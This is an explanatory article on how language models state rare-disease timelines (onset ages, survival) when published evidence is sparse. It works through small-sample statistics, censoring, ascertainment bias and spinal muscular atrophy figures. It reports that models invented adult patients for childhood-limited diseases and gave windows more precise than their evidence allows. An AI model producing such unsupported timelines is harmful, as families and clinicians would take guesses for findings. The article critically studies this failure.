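# Disease timelines from clinical language models when evidence is sparse

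## Disease timelines and the prompts that ask for them

The natural history of a disease is how it develops in people who receive no treatment that changes its course. Doctors describe it with ages and durations. An onset window is the range of ages or times in which a disease, or one of its symptoms, begins. A milestone is a dated event in the disease's course, such as losing the ability to walk. Prognosis is the outlook for a patient or group of patients, including the effect of any treatment they receive.

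Patients, parents and researchers now ask about disease timelines using large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to answer in fluent prose. Large studies usually support the answers for common diseases, but the published record for a rare disease may cover a few dozen patients or fewer, and a model can still reply that symptoms begin "between 18 and 30 months". Such a range is an unsupported window if nobody can produce adequate evidence for it. The range may still be correct, but a family reading it cannot tell whether it is a research finding or a guess.

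By the usual definition, a rare disease affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. In *First steps toward building natural history of diseases computationally*, Groza, Rayabsri and colleagues (2025) count more than 7,000 rare diseases, which together affect 3.5% to 5.9% of the world's population. Most of these diseases have no established treatment protocol.

Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, shows what a compiled natural history looks like. *Natural history of rare diseases using natural language processing* (2024) traces its early years through hospital reports. In the first two years, the children have long convulsive seizures triggered by fever, often severe enough for hospital care. They then develop new types of seizure and resistance to drugs, and after the age of two or three they develop problems other than seizures. This is the course under ordinary care, since drug resistance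 can only be observed in children who take drugs, but researchers often extend the term "natural history" to cover it.

### Which age the number refers to

Suppose a girl has her first seizure at six months, receives a genetic diagnosis at four years and appears in a medical journal at nine. Only the age of six months belongs in an onset window, but the article may open with "a nine-year-old girl" and give the age at first symptom several paragraphs later or not at all. Anyone who compiles ages from such articles, by hand or with a model, can pick up the wrong one. The wrong age is usually too high, because diagnosis and publication come after the first symptom unless screening or a relative's test found the disease early.

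Hospital records have the same problem. *Drivers of Diagnostic Delay in Mitochondrial Disease* extracted symptoms from the clinical notes of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York and split them at the date when a clinician first suspected the disease, because doctors tend to record more features once they have a diagnosis in mind. The Dravet study used the median age at which a term first appeared in the children's reports. This reflects when a doctor first wrote the symptom down, which can be later than when a parent first saw it.

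*Large-scale evaluation of outcomes after a genetic diagnosis in children* uses yet another age, the patient's age at recruitment into the study. It groups patients who share a genetic diagnosis (79 people with KBG syndrome, 30 with a disorder of the gene *CTNNB1* and 20 with Sotos syndrome), arranges their features by that age, and calls the result a "quasi-natural history". The qualifier is fair because a feature present in a twelve-year-old recruit could have begun at any time in the previous twelve years.

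### Where timing data are kept

A few public sources hold most of the field's information on disease timing. GeneReviews, a collection of expert-written chapters on genetic diseases, started in 1993 and tends to describe timing in prose. According to its chapter on Noonan syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects the face, heart and growth, the typical facial appearance "shows considerable change with age".

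Orphanet, a European resource on rare diseases, publishes downloadable data called Orphadata, which include an onset category for many diseases. These categories can be very coarse. For example, the rare-disease website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives the age at onset of Noonan syndrome as "at a variety of ages", in an entry that lists an Orphanet identifier as its source.

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a standard vocabulary of symptoms and signs that includes onset categories such as "neonatal". A companion table, HPOA, links these terms to diseases. According to *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, the HPO team annotated the diseases in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic conditions, and added information from the medical literature and Orphanet. Agreement between HPOA and Orphanet is therefore not always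 independent confirmation.

Phenopackets are individual case records in a standard format. Some include the age at which each symptom began, so a researcher can work out the spread of ages directly. Patient registries enrol people who have a disease and collect information on them over time. Santoro, Barisic and colleagues, in *Health outcomes and drug utilisation in children with Noonan syndrome*, used data from 11 European registries of congenital anomalies to analyse survival, hospital stays, surgery and prescriptions in 175 liveborn children over their first ten years of life. A registry that covers a whole population has an advantage over a collection of case reports because it also includes patients whose cases nobody chose to write up.

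### What a model remembers and what it looks up

A language model can answer a question about timing from parametric memory, meaning what it can state from training alone. This information is stored in the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, with no record of which paper an age came from. With retrieval, software finds documents or database records and gives them to the model to answer from, so a reader can check the answer against them. Even then, the model can still draw on parametric memory, so a model given five papers can add an age that none of them contains.

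In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) tested what six models could recall from parametric memory. They gave the models the names and synonyms of 10,892 Orphanet diseases and asked for each disease's core features and causal genes. They translated the features into HPO terms and compared them with the curated lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of terms two lists share by the number of distinct terms across both. Two lists of fifteen terms with three in common score 0.11. The median score was below 0.10 for all six models. Results for genes were much better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered a median of 64% of the known causal genes and GPT-4o 61%.

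A second measure, which gives credit for closely related terms, raised the two commercial models' scores on features to about 0.55, so many of their answers were close to the right term but didn't match it. Groza and colleagues attribute the gap between genes and features to wording. A gene has one standard symbol used throughout the literature, whereas writers describe a symptom in many ways. By that reasoning, ages should be harder still, because "at 14 months", "in the second year" and "as a toddler" can all describe the same child. However, the study did not ask for ages, and its models are old by the standards of late 2026.

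### Past, future and typical course

Researchers use the words "timeline", "trajectory" and "natural history" for three different tasks, so readers can mistake a good result on one task for evidence about another.

One task is to reconstruct a patient's past from notes, which contain at least part of the answer. In *CRAFT*, He, Arif and colleagues (2026) had four models sort patients' symptoms into successive stages. The models were given 3,166 short reports of health problems after COVID-19 vaccination, each with a list of the patient's symptoms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the complete reference timeline most often, in 36% to 38% of reports, depending on the set-up. The two human annotators agreed 93% of the time, but they were reviewing drafts by another model, GPT-4o mini, which probably made agreement easier.

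*CRAFT* fails a whole report for a single misplaced symptom. Noroozizadeh, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *PMOA-TTS*, used a more lenient measure on published case reports. They had Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 turn 124,699 reports into lists of events, each with a time in hours before or after the patient's hospital admission. On 20 cases that physicians had annotated by hand, the method put more than 90% of event pairs in the right order, and DeepSeek-R1's descriptions of the events matched the physicians' about 80% of the time. Bannour, Assié and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*, do similar work on French clinical narratives.

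Forecasting a patient's future from records differs from reconstructing a past timeline because no document contains the answer yet. Dana-Farber's *Clinical Risk-Assessment Model Predicts Future Diseases Based on Existing Patient Data* describes an algorithm that revises a person's risk of later diseases as their clinical history grows. The terminology doesn't make the distinction clear. Shmatko, Jung and Gerstung (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, use "natural history" for what a model learns from health records. Reconstructed timelines can also be used for forecasting. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used the timelines they extracted to predict survival, and their best models reached a concordance of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every comparable pair of patients correctly. The patients' doctors had published their cases,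 so the figure may not apply to an ordinary clinic.

The remaining task is to state a disease's typical course. The input can be just the name of a disease, and a correct answer summarizes many patients. To produce such a summary, researchers in the Dravet study collected the reports of 56 children, compared them with those of two control groups of 275 and 281 children, found 76 terms characteristic of Dravet syndrome, and ordered them by median age at first appearance. Every age in the resulting timeline can be traced to a set of reports.

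A trajectory prompt is a request for a model to describe how a disease unfolds over time, with ages, stages or durations. The model can produce this summary whether or not anyone has done the kind of work that the Dravet researchers did. A model that is good at putting the events of a written report in order can still be wrong about how a disease behaves in people nobody has written about. Readers also usually treat the typical course as a forecast. A parent who learns that children with a disease lose the ability to walk at about ten will count the years of walking their own child has left.

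### The Monarch Initiative's template

A trajectory prompt can be one line typed by a worried parent or part of a long professional document. The Monarch Initiative, which curates data on diseases and their features, is building DisMech, a database of disease mechanisms. Mungall and Caufield (2026), in *DisMech*, describe the database as a test of AI agents in biomedical curation. It covered about 500 disorders in February 2026. According to the Monarch Initiative's *Agentic Curation Guide*, the curators work with Claude Code, an AI agent that checks evidence against PubMed abstracts. They also send research agents a standard template with the disease name filled in.

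The Monarch Initiative's *Noonan Syndrome 6* (2026) reproduces the template in full. Noonan syndrome 6 is the very rare form of Noonan syndrome caused by variants in the gene *NRAS*. Falcon, a literature-search agent from the company Edison, ran the prompt on 18 August 2026. The template has fifteen parts and covers timing mainly in part 8, "Temporal Development", and part 11, "Outcome/Prognosis". Part 3 also has a line on symptom onset.

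| Line in the template | Options printed beside it | Natural form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Age of symptom onset, for each symptom (part 3) | neonatal, childhood, adult-onset, late-onset | a stage of life |
| Typical age of onset (part 8) | congenital, pediatric, adult, geriatric | a stage of life |
| Disease stages (part 8) | early, intermediate, advanced, end-stage | a sequence |
| Progression rate (part 8) | rapid, slow, variable | one word |
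| Critical periods (part 8) | none | a time window |
| Survival rate (part 11) | 5-year, 10-year, overall | percentages |
| Life expectancy (part 11) | with and without treatment | years, possibly two figures |
| Mortality rate (part 11) | none | a rate |

Most of Part 8 requires little precision, since an agent can answer with a word from the list and never name an age. The exception is the line on critical periods, which the template explains as "time windows of vulnerability or opportunity for intervention" and for which it offers no rough categories. Part 11 requires much more precision, because a five-year survival rate has to be a number. Under "Output Format", the closing instructions also call for "specific details (numbers, percentages, gene names, variant nomenclature)" in every part of the answer.

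The last item under "Output Format" in the template is an instruction to indicate clearly when information is "not available or not applicable for this disease", and it applies to all the parts. Falcon's report on Noonan syndrome 6 stated that no reliable survival curve or life expectancy exists, but one report is not enough to tell whether the instruction or the agent's design produced that caution.

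The instruction sets no threshold for "available", so an age from a single patient would satisfy it. The template also does not require the number of patients behind an age, or a note on whether it is the age at first symptom or at diagnosis. The instruction falls short of a gap flag, which is an explicit statement of which timing evidence is missing and why. The template does require citations for all clinical claims, preferably with a PMID (the number that identifies a record in the PubMed literature database), so readers can follow up the sources. But it gives priority to sources from 2023 and 2024, which is an odd preference for diseases whose best patient series may be much older.

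Curators can tighten the wording for a particular disease. For another subtype, the Monarch Initiative's *Noonan Syndrome 11* includes an added instruction to the agent that the subject is not "any other numbered Noonan syndrome type". Without it, the agent could fill gaps with material from the literature on Noonan syndrome as a whole, which is far larger than that on any of its rarer subtypes.

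The database that receives the answers can store both exact and approximate ages. It has optional fields for the minimum, mean and maximum age at onset in years. The Monarch Initiative defines the mean as one "reported in a cohort study", that is, a study of a defined group of patients. The definitions of the minimum and maximum don't require a cohort study, so two case reports could fill those fields. The Monarch Initiative's *onset_category* page allows an HPO category instead when only "an approximate developmental stage is known". Its *DisMech Design Decisions* rules out using the database as a clinical-care guideline or as diagnostic support for individual patients.

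### Why researchers want these answers

Compiling a disease's natural history by hand is slow and thankless. Synapse, a research-data platform, ran a public timeline of natural-history observations and asked scientists to fill it in, but they mostly did not, even when offered gift cards and a line on their CVs as database editors. Synapse's *Extracting insights from scientific publications using large language models* (2025) describes how the team turned to GPT-4 to avoid reading and curating hundreds of papers itself.

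Drug development adds some urgency, because researchers designing a trial need to know how patients change without the drug before they can decide what to measure and for how long. *Clinical signatures of SYNGAP1-related disorders through data integration* (2025) makes this case for a genetic disorder that causes epilepsy, autism and intellectual disability. The disorder is relatively common for its kind, but its course over time was largely unexplored, so the researchers had to piece it together from the medical records of 158 people and the insurance claims of 246.

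The Noonan syndrome paper by Groza and colleagues extends the idea furthest, from the typical course of a disease to the care of actual patients. Existing knowledge bases list the features of a rare disease but often have little on when each one appears or how it changes. The researchers propose a framework in which language models fill this gap by documenting the trajectory of each feature of Noonan syndrome. The researchers then validate the output against rare-disease knowledge bases and use it to coordinate care, with electronic health records from the Undiagnosed Diseases Program Singapore.

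Validation against a knowledge base can confirm that a feature belongs to Noonan syndrome, but rarely the age at which it appears, because the framework was built to address missing ages. Hospital records could help because they contain dated observations, but patients in a programme for undiagnosed diseases are likely to be unusual cases.

Noonan syndrome is also an easy subject for a first attempt. The Monarch Initiative page cites an estimate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500 live births, which puts the syndrome at the edge of the definition of a rare disease, and a model could have learned from a large literature. For Noonan syndrome 6, the strongest evidence Falcon found was a series of 19 people from 13 families, published in 2017.

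## What a few published cases can show about timing

Many rare diseases have fewer published cases than this series of nineteen people, and researchers still learn from them. Opladen, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Trial Readiness*, describe a method for diseases that have no patient registry, which reconstructs the disease's course from published case reports. Researchers have already done this for more than 800 people with ultra-rare inherited conditions such as Farber disease and sialic acid storage disease.

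Whether a set of cases is sparse depends on the claim it is meant to support. Suppose three children had their first symptom at 14, 20 and 31 months. These cases show that the disease can begin as early as 14 months. They also give a rough idea of the typical age. Half of all patients fall below the median age at onset and half above it, so three randomly chosen patients all fall on the same side a quarter of the time. The other 75% of the time, the range from the earliest to the latest onset contains the median.

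Timing evidence is sparse when it shows that something happens at certain ages, but not how early or late it can happen or how many patients never experience it. An onset window is a much stronger claim than a list of ages at which something has happened, because it covers nearly all patients, including those with the earliest and latest onset.

### The chance that the next patient falls outside the range

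If a fourth child with the disease comes to a clinic, and nothing sets that child apart from the other three, the new child is equally likely to be the youngest, second youngest, third youngest or oldest of the four at onset. Two of those four positions, youngest and oldest, lie outside the published range, so the chance that the new child falls outside it is 50%.

The same argument works for any number of cases. With n published cases, the new patient can take any of n + 1 places in the age order, and the first and last are outside the published range, so the chance is 2/(n + 1). That is 20% for 9 cases and 10% for 19. The result assumes only that there are no ties and that the patients are what statisticians call "exchangeable", meaning that swapping them around would not change any of the probabilities. The ages don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Rounding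 ages to whole years produces ties, which make the chance a little smaller.

The 50% is an average over all possible sets of three cases. If the three published children happen to have unusually similar ages for the disease, the chance that the next patient falls outside their range is higher, but we can't know this from the three ages alone. The formula also doesn't estimate how far outside the range the next patient might fall.

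A 10% chance for 19 cases means that such ranges cover 90% of patients on average. Many individual ranges cover less. Anyone who wants to be 95% confident that the observed range covers at least 90% of patients needs about 46 cases. To see why, give every patient a percentile for age at onset, from 0 for the earliest to 100 for the latest. The range is too narrow if the lowest and highest percentiles in the sample are less than 90 points apart, which can happen in two ways:

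- Every patient in the sample is above the 10th percentile. The chance of this is 0.9^n.
- The lowest patient is in the bottom 10%, and all the others are within 90 points above that patient. The chance of this is n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1).

With 46 cases, these chances are 0.8% and 4.0%, or 4.8% in total. With 45 cases, the total is 5.2%, just over the limit. This calculation assumes that the patients are independent random draws from everyone with the disease, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

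### Complications that nobody has reported yet

Small series also lead to claims that something does not happen, such as "the heart is not affected". If a complication affects a share p of patients, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 10 patients the limit is 26%, so finding no heart disease in ten patients is still compatible with heart disease in about a quarter of all patients.

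The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n. It gives 30% for 10 patients, which is a little too high, and 10% for 30 patients, where the exact figure is 9.5%.

| Published cases | Chance that the next patient falls outside their range | Chance that their range covers at least 90% of patients | Upper limit for a complication that none of them had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 3% | 63% |
| 9 | 20% | 23% | 28% |
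| 19 | 10% | 58% | 15% |
| 46 | 4% | 95% | 6% |

Only patients doctors followed for long enough should count towards n. If a complication begins after the age of 20 and doctors followed only four of the ten patients past that age, n is 4 and the limit is 53%.

### Why case reports rarely meet the assumptions

All the figures in the table are best-case estimates, because published patients are seldom a random sample and some are related. If relatives with the same variant tend to develop symptoms at similar ages, the 19 people with Noonan syndrome 6, who come from 13 families, provide less information than 19 unrelated people would. If relatives matched exactly, the series would amount to 13 cases, and the chance that a patient from a new family falls outside the range would rise from 10% to 14%.

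The same patient can also appear in two published reports and be counted as two people. *Natural history of Lafora disease*, a review of case reports on a severe inherited epilepsy, used a statistical model that allows for clusters of related observations, but warns that it may have missed some duplicates because journals anonymise patients. It also notes that single cases with unusual features may be more likely to get published. Such cases can widen the published range beyond the true one or shift it, so the error is not always in the same direction.

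Shyr, Tinker and colleagues (2026), in *An EHR-based framework for modeling growth curves and constructing growth centile charts*, note that many growth charts for genetic disorders come from historical patient groups. Those patients grew up before better diagnosis and treatment changed the course of these disorders, so a child born today is not exchangeable with them.

### Patients who have not reached the event

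Published cases usually include some patients who had not yet had the event when observation ended. Statisticians call this censoring. We know only that the event, if it happens at all, comes after the patient's last visit. Suppose five children have a disease that causes seizures. Three had their first seizure at ages 2, 4 and 6. The other two had not had one when doctors last saw them, at ages 3 and 8.

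The median of the three observed ages is 4. Treating the last visits as seizures gives the ages 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, whose median is also 4. Both shortcuts lose the information that two children stayed seizure-free beyond their recorded ages. The Kaplan–Meier method keeps this information. For each age at which a seizure occurs, it calculates the share of children still under observation and seizure-free who get past that age without a seizure. It then multiplies these shares together.

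| Age | Event | Children at risk just before | Share who get past this age | Estimated share still free of seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | first seizure | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | last visit | 4 | no change | 0.80 |
| 4 | first seizure | 3 | 2/3 | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 6 | first seizure | 2 | 1/2 | 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 |
| 8 | last visit | 1 | no change | 0.27 |

The median is 6 years, the first age at which the estimate falls to one half or below. The child last seen at age 3 counts at age 2 and then leaves the calculation. Because the estimate never reaches zero, we can't set an upper limit on the age of onset from these data. The observed seizures began between 2 and 6 years, but it would be wrong to give that as the onset range for the disease.

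In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) ran the same comparison on 1,000 simulated patients, using settings that censor about 31% of patients on average. The true median was 25.0 years. Dropping the censored patients gave 22.1, and the Kaplan–Meier method gave 25.1.

The method assumes that patients lost to follow-up face the same risks as those who stay under observation. In the Lafora review, the researchers worried that some of the patients lost to follow-up had died, which would make survival look too long. They recalculated assuming that all the patients lost to follow-up had died, and still found that at least 20% of patients survived for ten years.

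Deaths must be analyzed separately when the event of interest is something else, such as a first seizure. A child who dies can no longer have one, but an analyst who records the death as censoring assumes that the seizure is still to come. Alligon and colleagues cite data on stem-cell transplant recipients in which this mistake raised the estimated five-year risk of relapse from 32% to 52%.

### Patients who join a registry late

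Most registries enrol people at diagnosis, which can be decades after birth, so anyone who dies before diagnosis never enters. Counting enrolled patients as under observation from birth makes survival look better than it is, because they had to survive those early years to enrol. The remedy is to count each patient as at risk only from the age at which they joined.

Suppose that, of the five children, the two who had their first seizures at 4 and 6 joined the registry at three and a half, and that it enrols only children who have not yet had a seizure. Only three children were under observation at age 2, so the estimated share who got past that age without a seizure is 2/3 instead of 4/5. At age 4, three children were at risk and two got past it without a seizure, which brings the estimate to 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. The median age at first seizure falls from 6 back to 4.

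Alligon and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in the French national registry of primary immunodeficiencies, a group of mostly inherited diseases of the immune system. They estimated that 30% of patients with common variable immunodeficiency die before age 62.3. When they ignored late entry, that age was 75.0. For very rare diseases, the correction for late entry becomes unstable when only a few patients are under observation at young ages, and an error at those ages affects the estimates for every later age.

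Both problems affect estimates for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva (FOP), a disease in which soft tissue gradually turns to bone. *Measures of mortality among people living with fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva* (Breskin, Popoola and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with those F. S. Kaplan and colleagues published in 2010. The median age at death among the 60 people who died in the earlier study was 40. When Kaplan's team added 371 living members of a patient association, the estimated median lifespan rose to 56, but that analysis did not allow for late entry. Breskin and colleagues allowed for late entry in a newer group of 250 people in the United States, 35 of whom died between 2017 and 2023, and estimated a median of 50.5.

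The rise from 40 to 56 is clear evidence of the effect of leaving people who are still alive out of the calculation. The drop from 56 to 50.5 is in the direction expected from correcting for late entry, but it is weaker evidence because the two studies covered different people and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (51 to 60 and 46.5 to 57.5). Five of the newer study's seven authors work for Regeneron, which sells a drug for FOP.

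All three figures appear in the medical literature, and a reader who sees "median age at death 40" in an abstract could easily mistake it for life expectancy.

### Who gets a diagnosis

Ascertainment bias is distortion that occurs because some patients are more likely than others to be diagnosed or have their cases published. No calculation can correct for it if the overlooked patients aren't in the data, so the best evidence comes from studies that found patients in a different way and compared the results.

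Inherited prion disease, a fatal brain disease caused by variants in the gene *PRNP*, is a good example. Most of the earlier data on its timing came from people who were already ill or dead when doctors reported them to surveillance centres, so carriers who stayed healthy into old age were rarely included. In *Mortality of Individuals With PRNP Variants Associated With Prion Disease*, Lian, Kotobelli and colleagues (2026) instead identified 99 people who had tested positive for the E200K variant while they had no symptoms, and traced what happened to them.

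The earlier data predicted about 27 deaths in this group, but only 18 occurred. The median age at death was 75, compared with 62 in the earlier data. Penetrance, the share of carriers who develop the disease by a given age, was 69% by age 80 instead of 96%. Since people with this variant usually die within a year of their first symptom, the age at onset is also higher by about as much as the age at death.

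Another explanation is that doctors miss prion disease in elderly patients, which would also make the ages in the earlier data too low. Lian and colleagues tested this by assuming surveillance had missed 75% of cases from age 60 onwards. The median rose only from 62 to 65, so missed diagnoses explain at most a small part of the gap. For another variant, D178N, the two approaches gave medians of 58 and 52, but with only six deaths, the difference could be due to chance.

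MODY, an inherited form of diabetes, classically appears before the age of 25. *Reduced penetrance of MODY-associated HNF1A/HNF4A variants but not GCK variants* (Mirshahi, Colclough and colleagues, 2022) compared four groups of people with disease-causing variants in the gene *HNF1A*. By the age of 40, 98% of patients referred for testing had diabetes, as did 86% of their relatives who carried a variant. The estimate was 49% for carriers in an American health system and 32% for carriers in UK Biobank, a large research study of volunteers. These last two groups had only 14 and 22 carriers, so the intervals are wide (25% to 78% and 17% to 55%), but both are well below the figure for referred patients.

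Mirshahi and colleagues tested whether milder variants in the general population could explain the gap by repeating the analysis with only variants that cut the protein short, which should have similar effects. The gap remained. *Assessing the Pathogenicity, Penetrance, and Expressivity of Putative Disease-Causing Variants* reports the same pattern for a single variant in a related gene, *HNF4A*. The estimated share of carriers with diabetes by age 40 was up to 75% based on a group of MODY patients, while the minimum estimate from UK Biobank was below 10%.

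Population studies are also biased. UK Biobank, for example, recruited people aged 40 to 70 who were willing and able to take part. *Population Prevalence, Penetrance, and Mortality for Genetically Confirmed MODY* suggests treating the clinic figures as an upper bound and the population figures as a lower bound. The gap between them also varies by gene. For variants in *GCK*, which cause mildly raised blood sugar, Mirshahi and colleagues found similar penetrance in all four groups, between 89% and 97%. A general correction factor for ascertainment bias would therefore be wrong for many diseases.

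A registry that covers a whole population can still overrepresent severe cases because of its inclusion rules. The European registries that Santoro and colleagues used include only children diagnosed by their first birthday, but people with mild Noonan syndrome may not be diagnosed until adulthood. An estimated 92.4% of the registered children were alive at ten, a lower survival rate than in another group of patients. Santoro and colleagues attribute the difference to the more severe cases in their data.

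Newborn screening finds patients before symptoms can influence who gets a diagnosis. In *Newborn Screening for 6 Lysosomal Storage Disorders in China*, researchers screened 50,108 babies for six inherited diseases in which cells cannot break down certain substances. They confirmed a disease in 27 babies and classified 24 of the cases as later-onset. That is about 54 cases per 100,000 births, compared with 7.6 to 25 in earlier reports, which suggests doctors had been missing many people with later or milder disease. But the classification is based partly on genetic variants and biomarkers, so nobody knows yet when these children will develop symptoms.

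### Who gets published

Only some diagnosed patients are written up in journals, which narrows the group further. In *Large-scale evaluation of outcomes after a genetic diagnosis in children*, clinicians reported that 772 of 4,237 families with a genetic diagnosis (18%) had been included in a scientific article. They did not know whether another 19% had been. All of these families had already joined a research study, and many had diseases whose genes had been discovered recently, which journals are keen to cover. The share is probably lower among patients outside research studies whose disease has been known for decades.

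Many people believe that severe cases are more likely to be published, but this bias is harder to measure than the bias in who gets a diagnosis. *Systematic quantitative modeling of the natural history of Aicardi syndrome* reconstructs the course of a rare brain disorder from 245 published cases, a large number for such a disease. Its researchers suspect a bias towards severe cases and, more recently, towards very mildly affected girls. They could not measure either bias because they had no unpublished patients for comparison. Adding more cases makes an estimate more precise, but it does not remove the bias if journals chose those cases for the same reasons.

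### How much onset data exists

For most diseases, the public databases have no estimate of onset age, not even a biased one. In *ChronoMedKG*, Ahmed, Firoozbakht and colleagues (2026) looked for onset data on the 17,080 diseases in PrimeKG, a large database that links diseases to genes, drugs and symptoms. HPOA has onset data for 1,429 of them (8.4%), Orphadata for 5,796 (33.9%) and Phenopackets for 518 (3.0%). Together they cover at most 7,743 diseases (45%), and fewer if any disease appears in more than one source. Some of the remaining diseases do have evidence, since PrimeKG also includes common diseases and the literature may contain ages that no curator has entered.

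Where timing data exist, they are usually one broad category for the whole disease. Orphadata lists the onset of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, as 1 to 5 years of age. That range is useful for the first symptom, but not for predicting when a child will stop walking or develop heart problems. HPOA's onset data have the same limitation.

Phenopackets are the exception, with 6,668 individual cases across 518 diseases, or about 13 per disease on average. With 13 cases, the next patient has a 1 in 7 chance of falling outside the observed range, even if the published patients are typical.

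## Ways a time window can go beyond its evidence

Suppose a database gives the onset of a disease as "childhood" and a model answers "between 4 and 6 years". The extra detail could be correct even if nobody has evidence for it, and a window that is supported by evidence could still be wrong.

### Unsupported and false

A time window is false if it doesn't match what happens to patients, and unsupported if it lacks adequate evidence, whether or not it matches. Suppose a model generates an onset window of 18 to 30 months for a newly discovered disease before anyone has published an age at onset. Ten years later, registry data show that nearly all patients had their first symptom between those ages. The window was true, but only by luck, and when the model generated it, a family had no better reason to rely on it than on any other range.

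Conversely, a better study can later correct an estimate that rested on good evidence. In the prion disease example from earlier, a doctor who quoted the surveillance figure for E200K carriers in 2020 had good evidence for it, but the age at death it gave was probably more than a decade too low.

Checking whether evidence supports a time window is usually easier than checking whether the window is correct. Proving a window false requires reliable data on when the disease begins, which nobody has for most rare diseases. Checking support only requires a search for the evidence. It also catches lucky guesses, which a test of accuracy alone rewards. Such guesses are easy to make when the age categories are broad. *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions* (Othman, Flaharty and colleagues, 2025) studied 282 conditions, most of which can begin in newborns,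 so a program that always answered "newborn" would score well without using any evidence.

### Five failures

The simplest failure is to give a time window when there is no evidence for one. Othman and colleagues asked models to briefly describe an adult patient with each of a set of conditions, including 33 that are limited to childhood because most patients die young or the symptoms go away. The models nearly always produced one. One description was of a 35-year-old with rhizomelic chondrodysplasia punctata, an inherited disease in which patients rarely live past the age of 10. The average age of the invented adults with childhood-limited diseases was about 33.

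Other windows have some evidence behind them but are more precise than it allows. "Ages 4 to 6" is consistent with a source that gives only "childhood", but so are ages 2 and 10. A model can also make this mistake by repeating a figure from a published study. Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is an inherited disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die, and type 1a begins in the first four weeks of life. *Association among biomarkers, phenotypes, and motor milestones in Chinese patients* gives a median survival of 2 months for type 1a, based on two infants whose ages are listed as 2 and 7 months. If those are the ages at death, the ordinary median is 4.5 months, and the figure of 2 comes from the Kaplan–Meier method, which takes the median as the age when estimated survival falls to one half. With two infants, that happens at the first death. A model that repeats "median survival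 2 months" quotes the study accurately, but two infants are too few to establish a typical survival time.

A model can also give a time window that belongs to a related disease or subtype. According to *Real-world multidisciplinary outcomes of onasemnogene abeparvovec monotherapy*, doctors divide SMA type 1 by the age at first signs: within four weeks for type 1a, within three months for type 1b, and between three and six months for type 1c. In *Comprehensive profile and natural history of pediatric patients with spinal muscular atrophy*, half of the infants with type 1a had died or needed permanent ventilation by 7 months. The median was 15 months for type 1b and more than two and a half years for type 1c. If the parent of a child with type 1c were given the type 1a figure, they would expect death or permanent ventilation about two years too early.

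Some time windows predate effective treatment. Until a few years ago, a timeline could correctly state that infants with SMA type 1 never learn to sit. Many now do, because new drugs change the course of the disease. The old timeline is still right for untreated infants and is wrong only when someone applies it to treated ones. In the prion disease example, the old figure was probably wrong even for the people it described.

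The last failure is to present a group's time window as one patient's. *5qSMA* describes 268 people with four copies of *SMN2*, a gene that partly compensates for the one missing in SMA. More copies usually mean milder disease. The median age at onset was 3.0 years, but the mean was 6.4 because some people first had symptoms much later. Telling parents "your child will become ill at three" treats the median as a prediction for one child and hides how widely the age at onset varied. The same mistake can be made with survival estimates.

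One sentence can contain several of these failures. An example is "Your baby will need a ventilator by seven months", said of a treated infant with type 1c. The seven-month figure is a group median from another subtype, doesn't account for treatment, and is stated as a forecast for one child.

### Spinal muscular atrophy type 1 with and without treatment

People with SMA lack a working copy of the gene *SMN1*, which makes a protein that motor nerve cells need. *SMN2* makes the same protein, but only about a tenth of its output is the full-length, functional form. Nusinersen, which won US approval in December 2016, and risdiplam, approved in 2020, increase the amount of functional protein made from *SMN2*. Onasemnogene abeparvovec, a gene therapy approved in 2019, supplies a working copy of *SMN1*.

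*Natural history of Type 1 spinal muscular atrophy* (Cances, Vlodavets and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the medical records of 60 untreated infants from nine countries. The median age at death or permanent ventilation, whichever came first, was 7.3 months, and the middle half of infants reached that point between 5.9 and 10.5 months. None sat without support. Several of the researchers work for Roche, which sells risdiplam, but two earlier American studies found similar medians of 8 and 10.5 months.

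The study, ANCHOVY, included only infants whose symptoms began between 28 days and three months of age. That matches the definition of type 1b, so a model that gives 7.3 months for "SMA type 1" is applying a subtype's figure to the whole type. The median for type 1b also varies between studies. It is about 7 months in ANCHOVY, 8 months in the Chinese study that had only two infants with type 1a, and 15 months in the other Chinese study.

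Untreated survival depends partly on supportive care. In ANCHOVY, the median age at death or permanent ventilation was 7.3 months, but the median age at death alone was 41.2 months because ventilators kept some infants alive. According to *Priority setting at the clinical level*, doctors in the Nordic countries considered invasive ventilation wrong for these infants, since it would not stop the progression to complete paralysis. An untreated infant's life expectancy therefore depended partly on the country. A timeline that gives an age at death without mentioning ventilation omits one of the main reasons that age varies.

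Treatment has changed the course much more. Cances and colleagues compared ANCHOVY with part 2 of FIREFISH, a trial of risdiplam. *Gene therapy in neuromuscular disorders* compares infants in STR1VE-EU, a European gene therapy trial, with untreated infants in an American study by the PNCR research network. In *Onasemnogene Abeparvovec in Type I Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, Pane, Coratti and colleagues (2026) followed 64 children in an Italian registry for two years after gene therapy.

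| Study and number of children | Treatment | Alive without permanent ventilation | Sat without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOVY, 60 | none | 7% at 18 months of age | none |
| PNCR, 23 | none | 26% at 14 months of age | none |
| FIREFISH part 2, 41 | risdiplam | 85% after 12 months of treatment | 24% after 12 months of treatment |
| STR1VE-EU, 32 | gene therapy | 97% at 14 months of age | 44% by 18 months of age |
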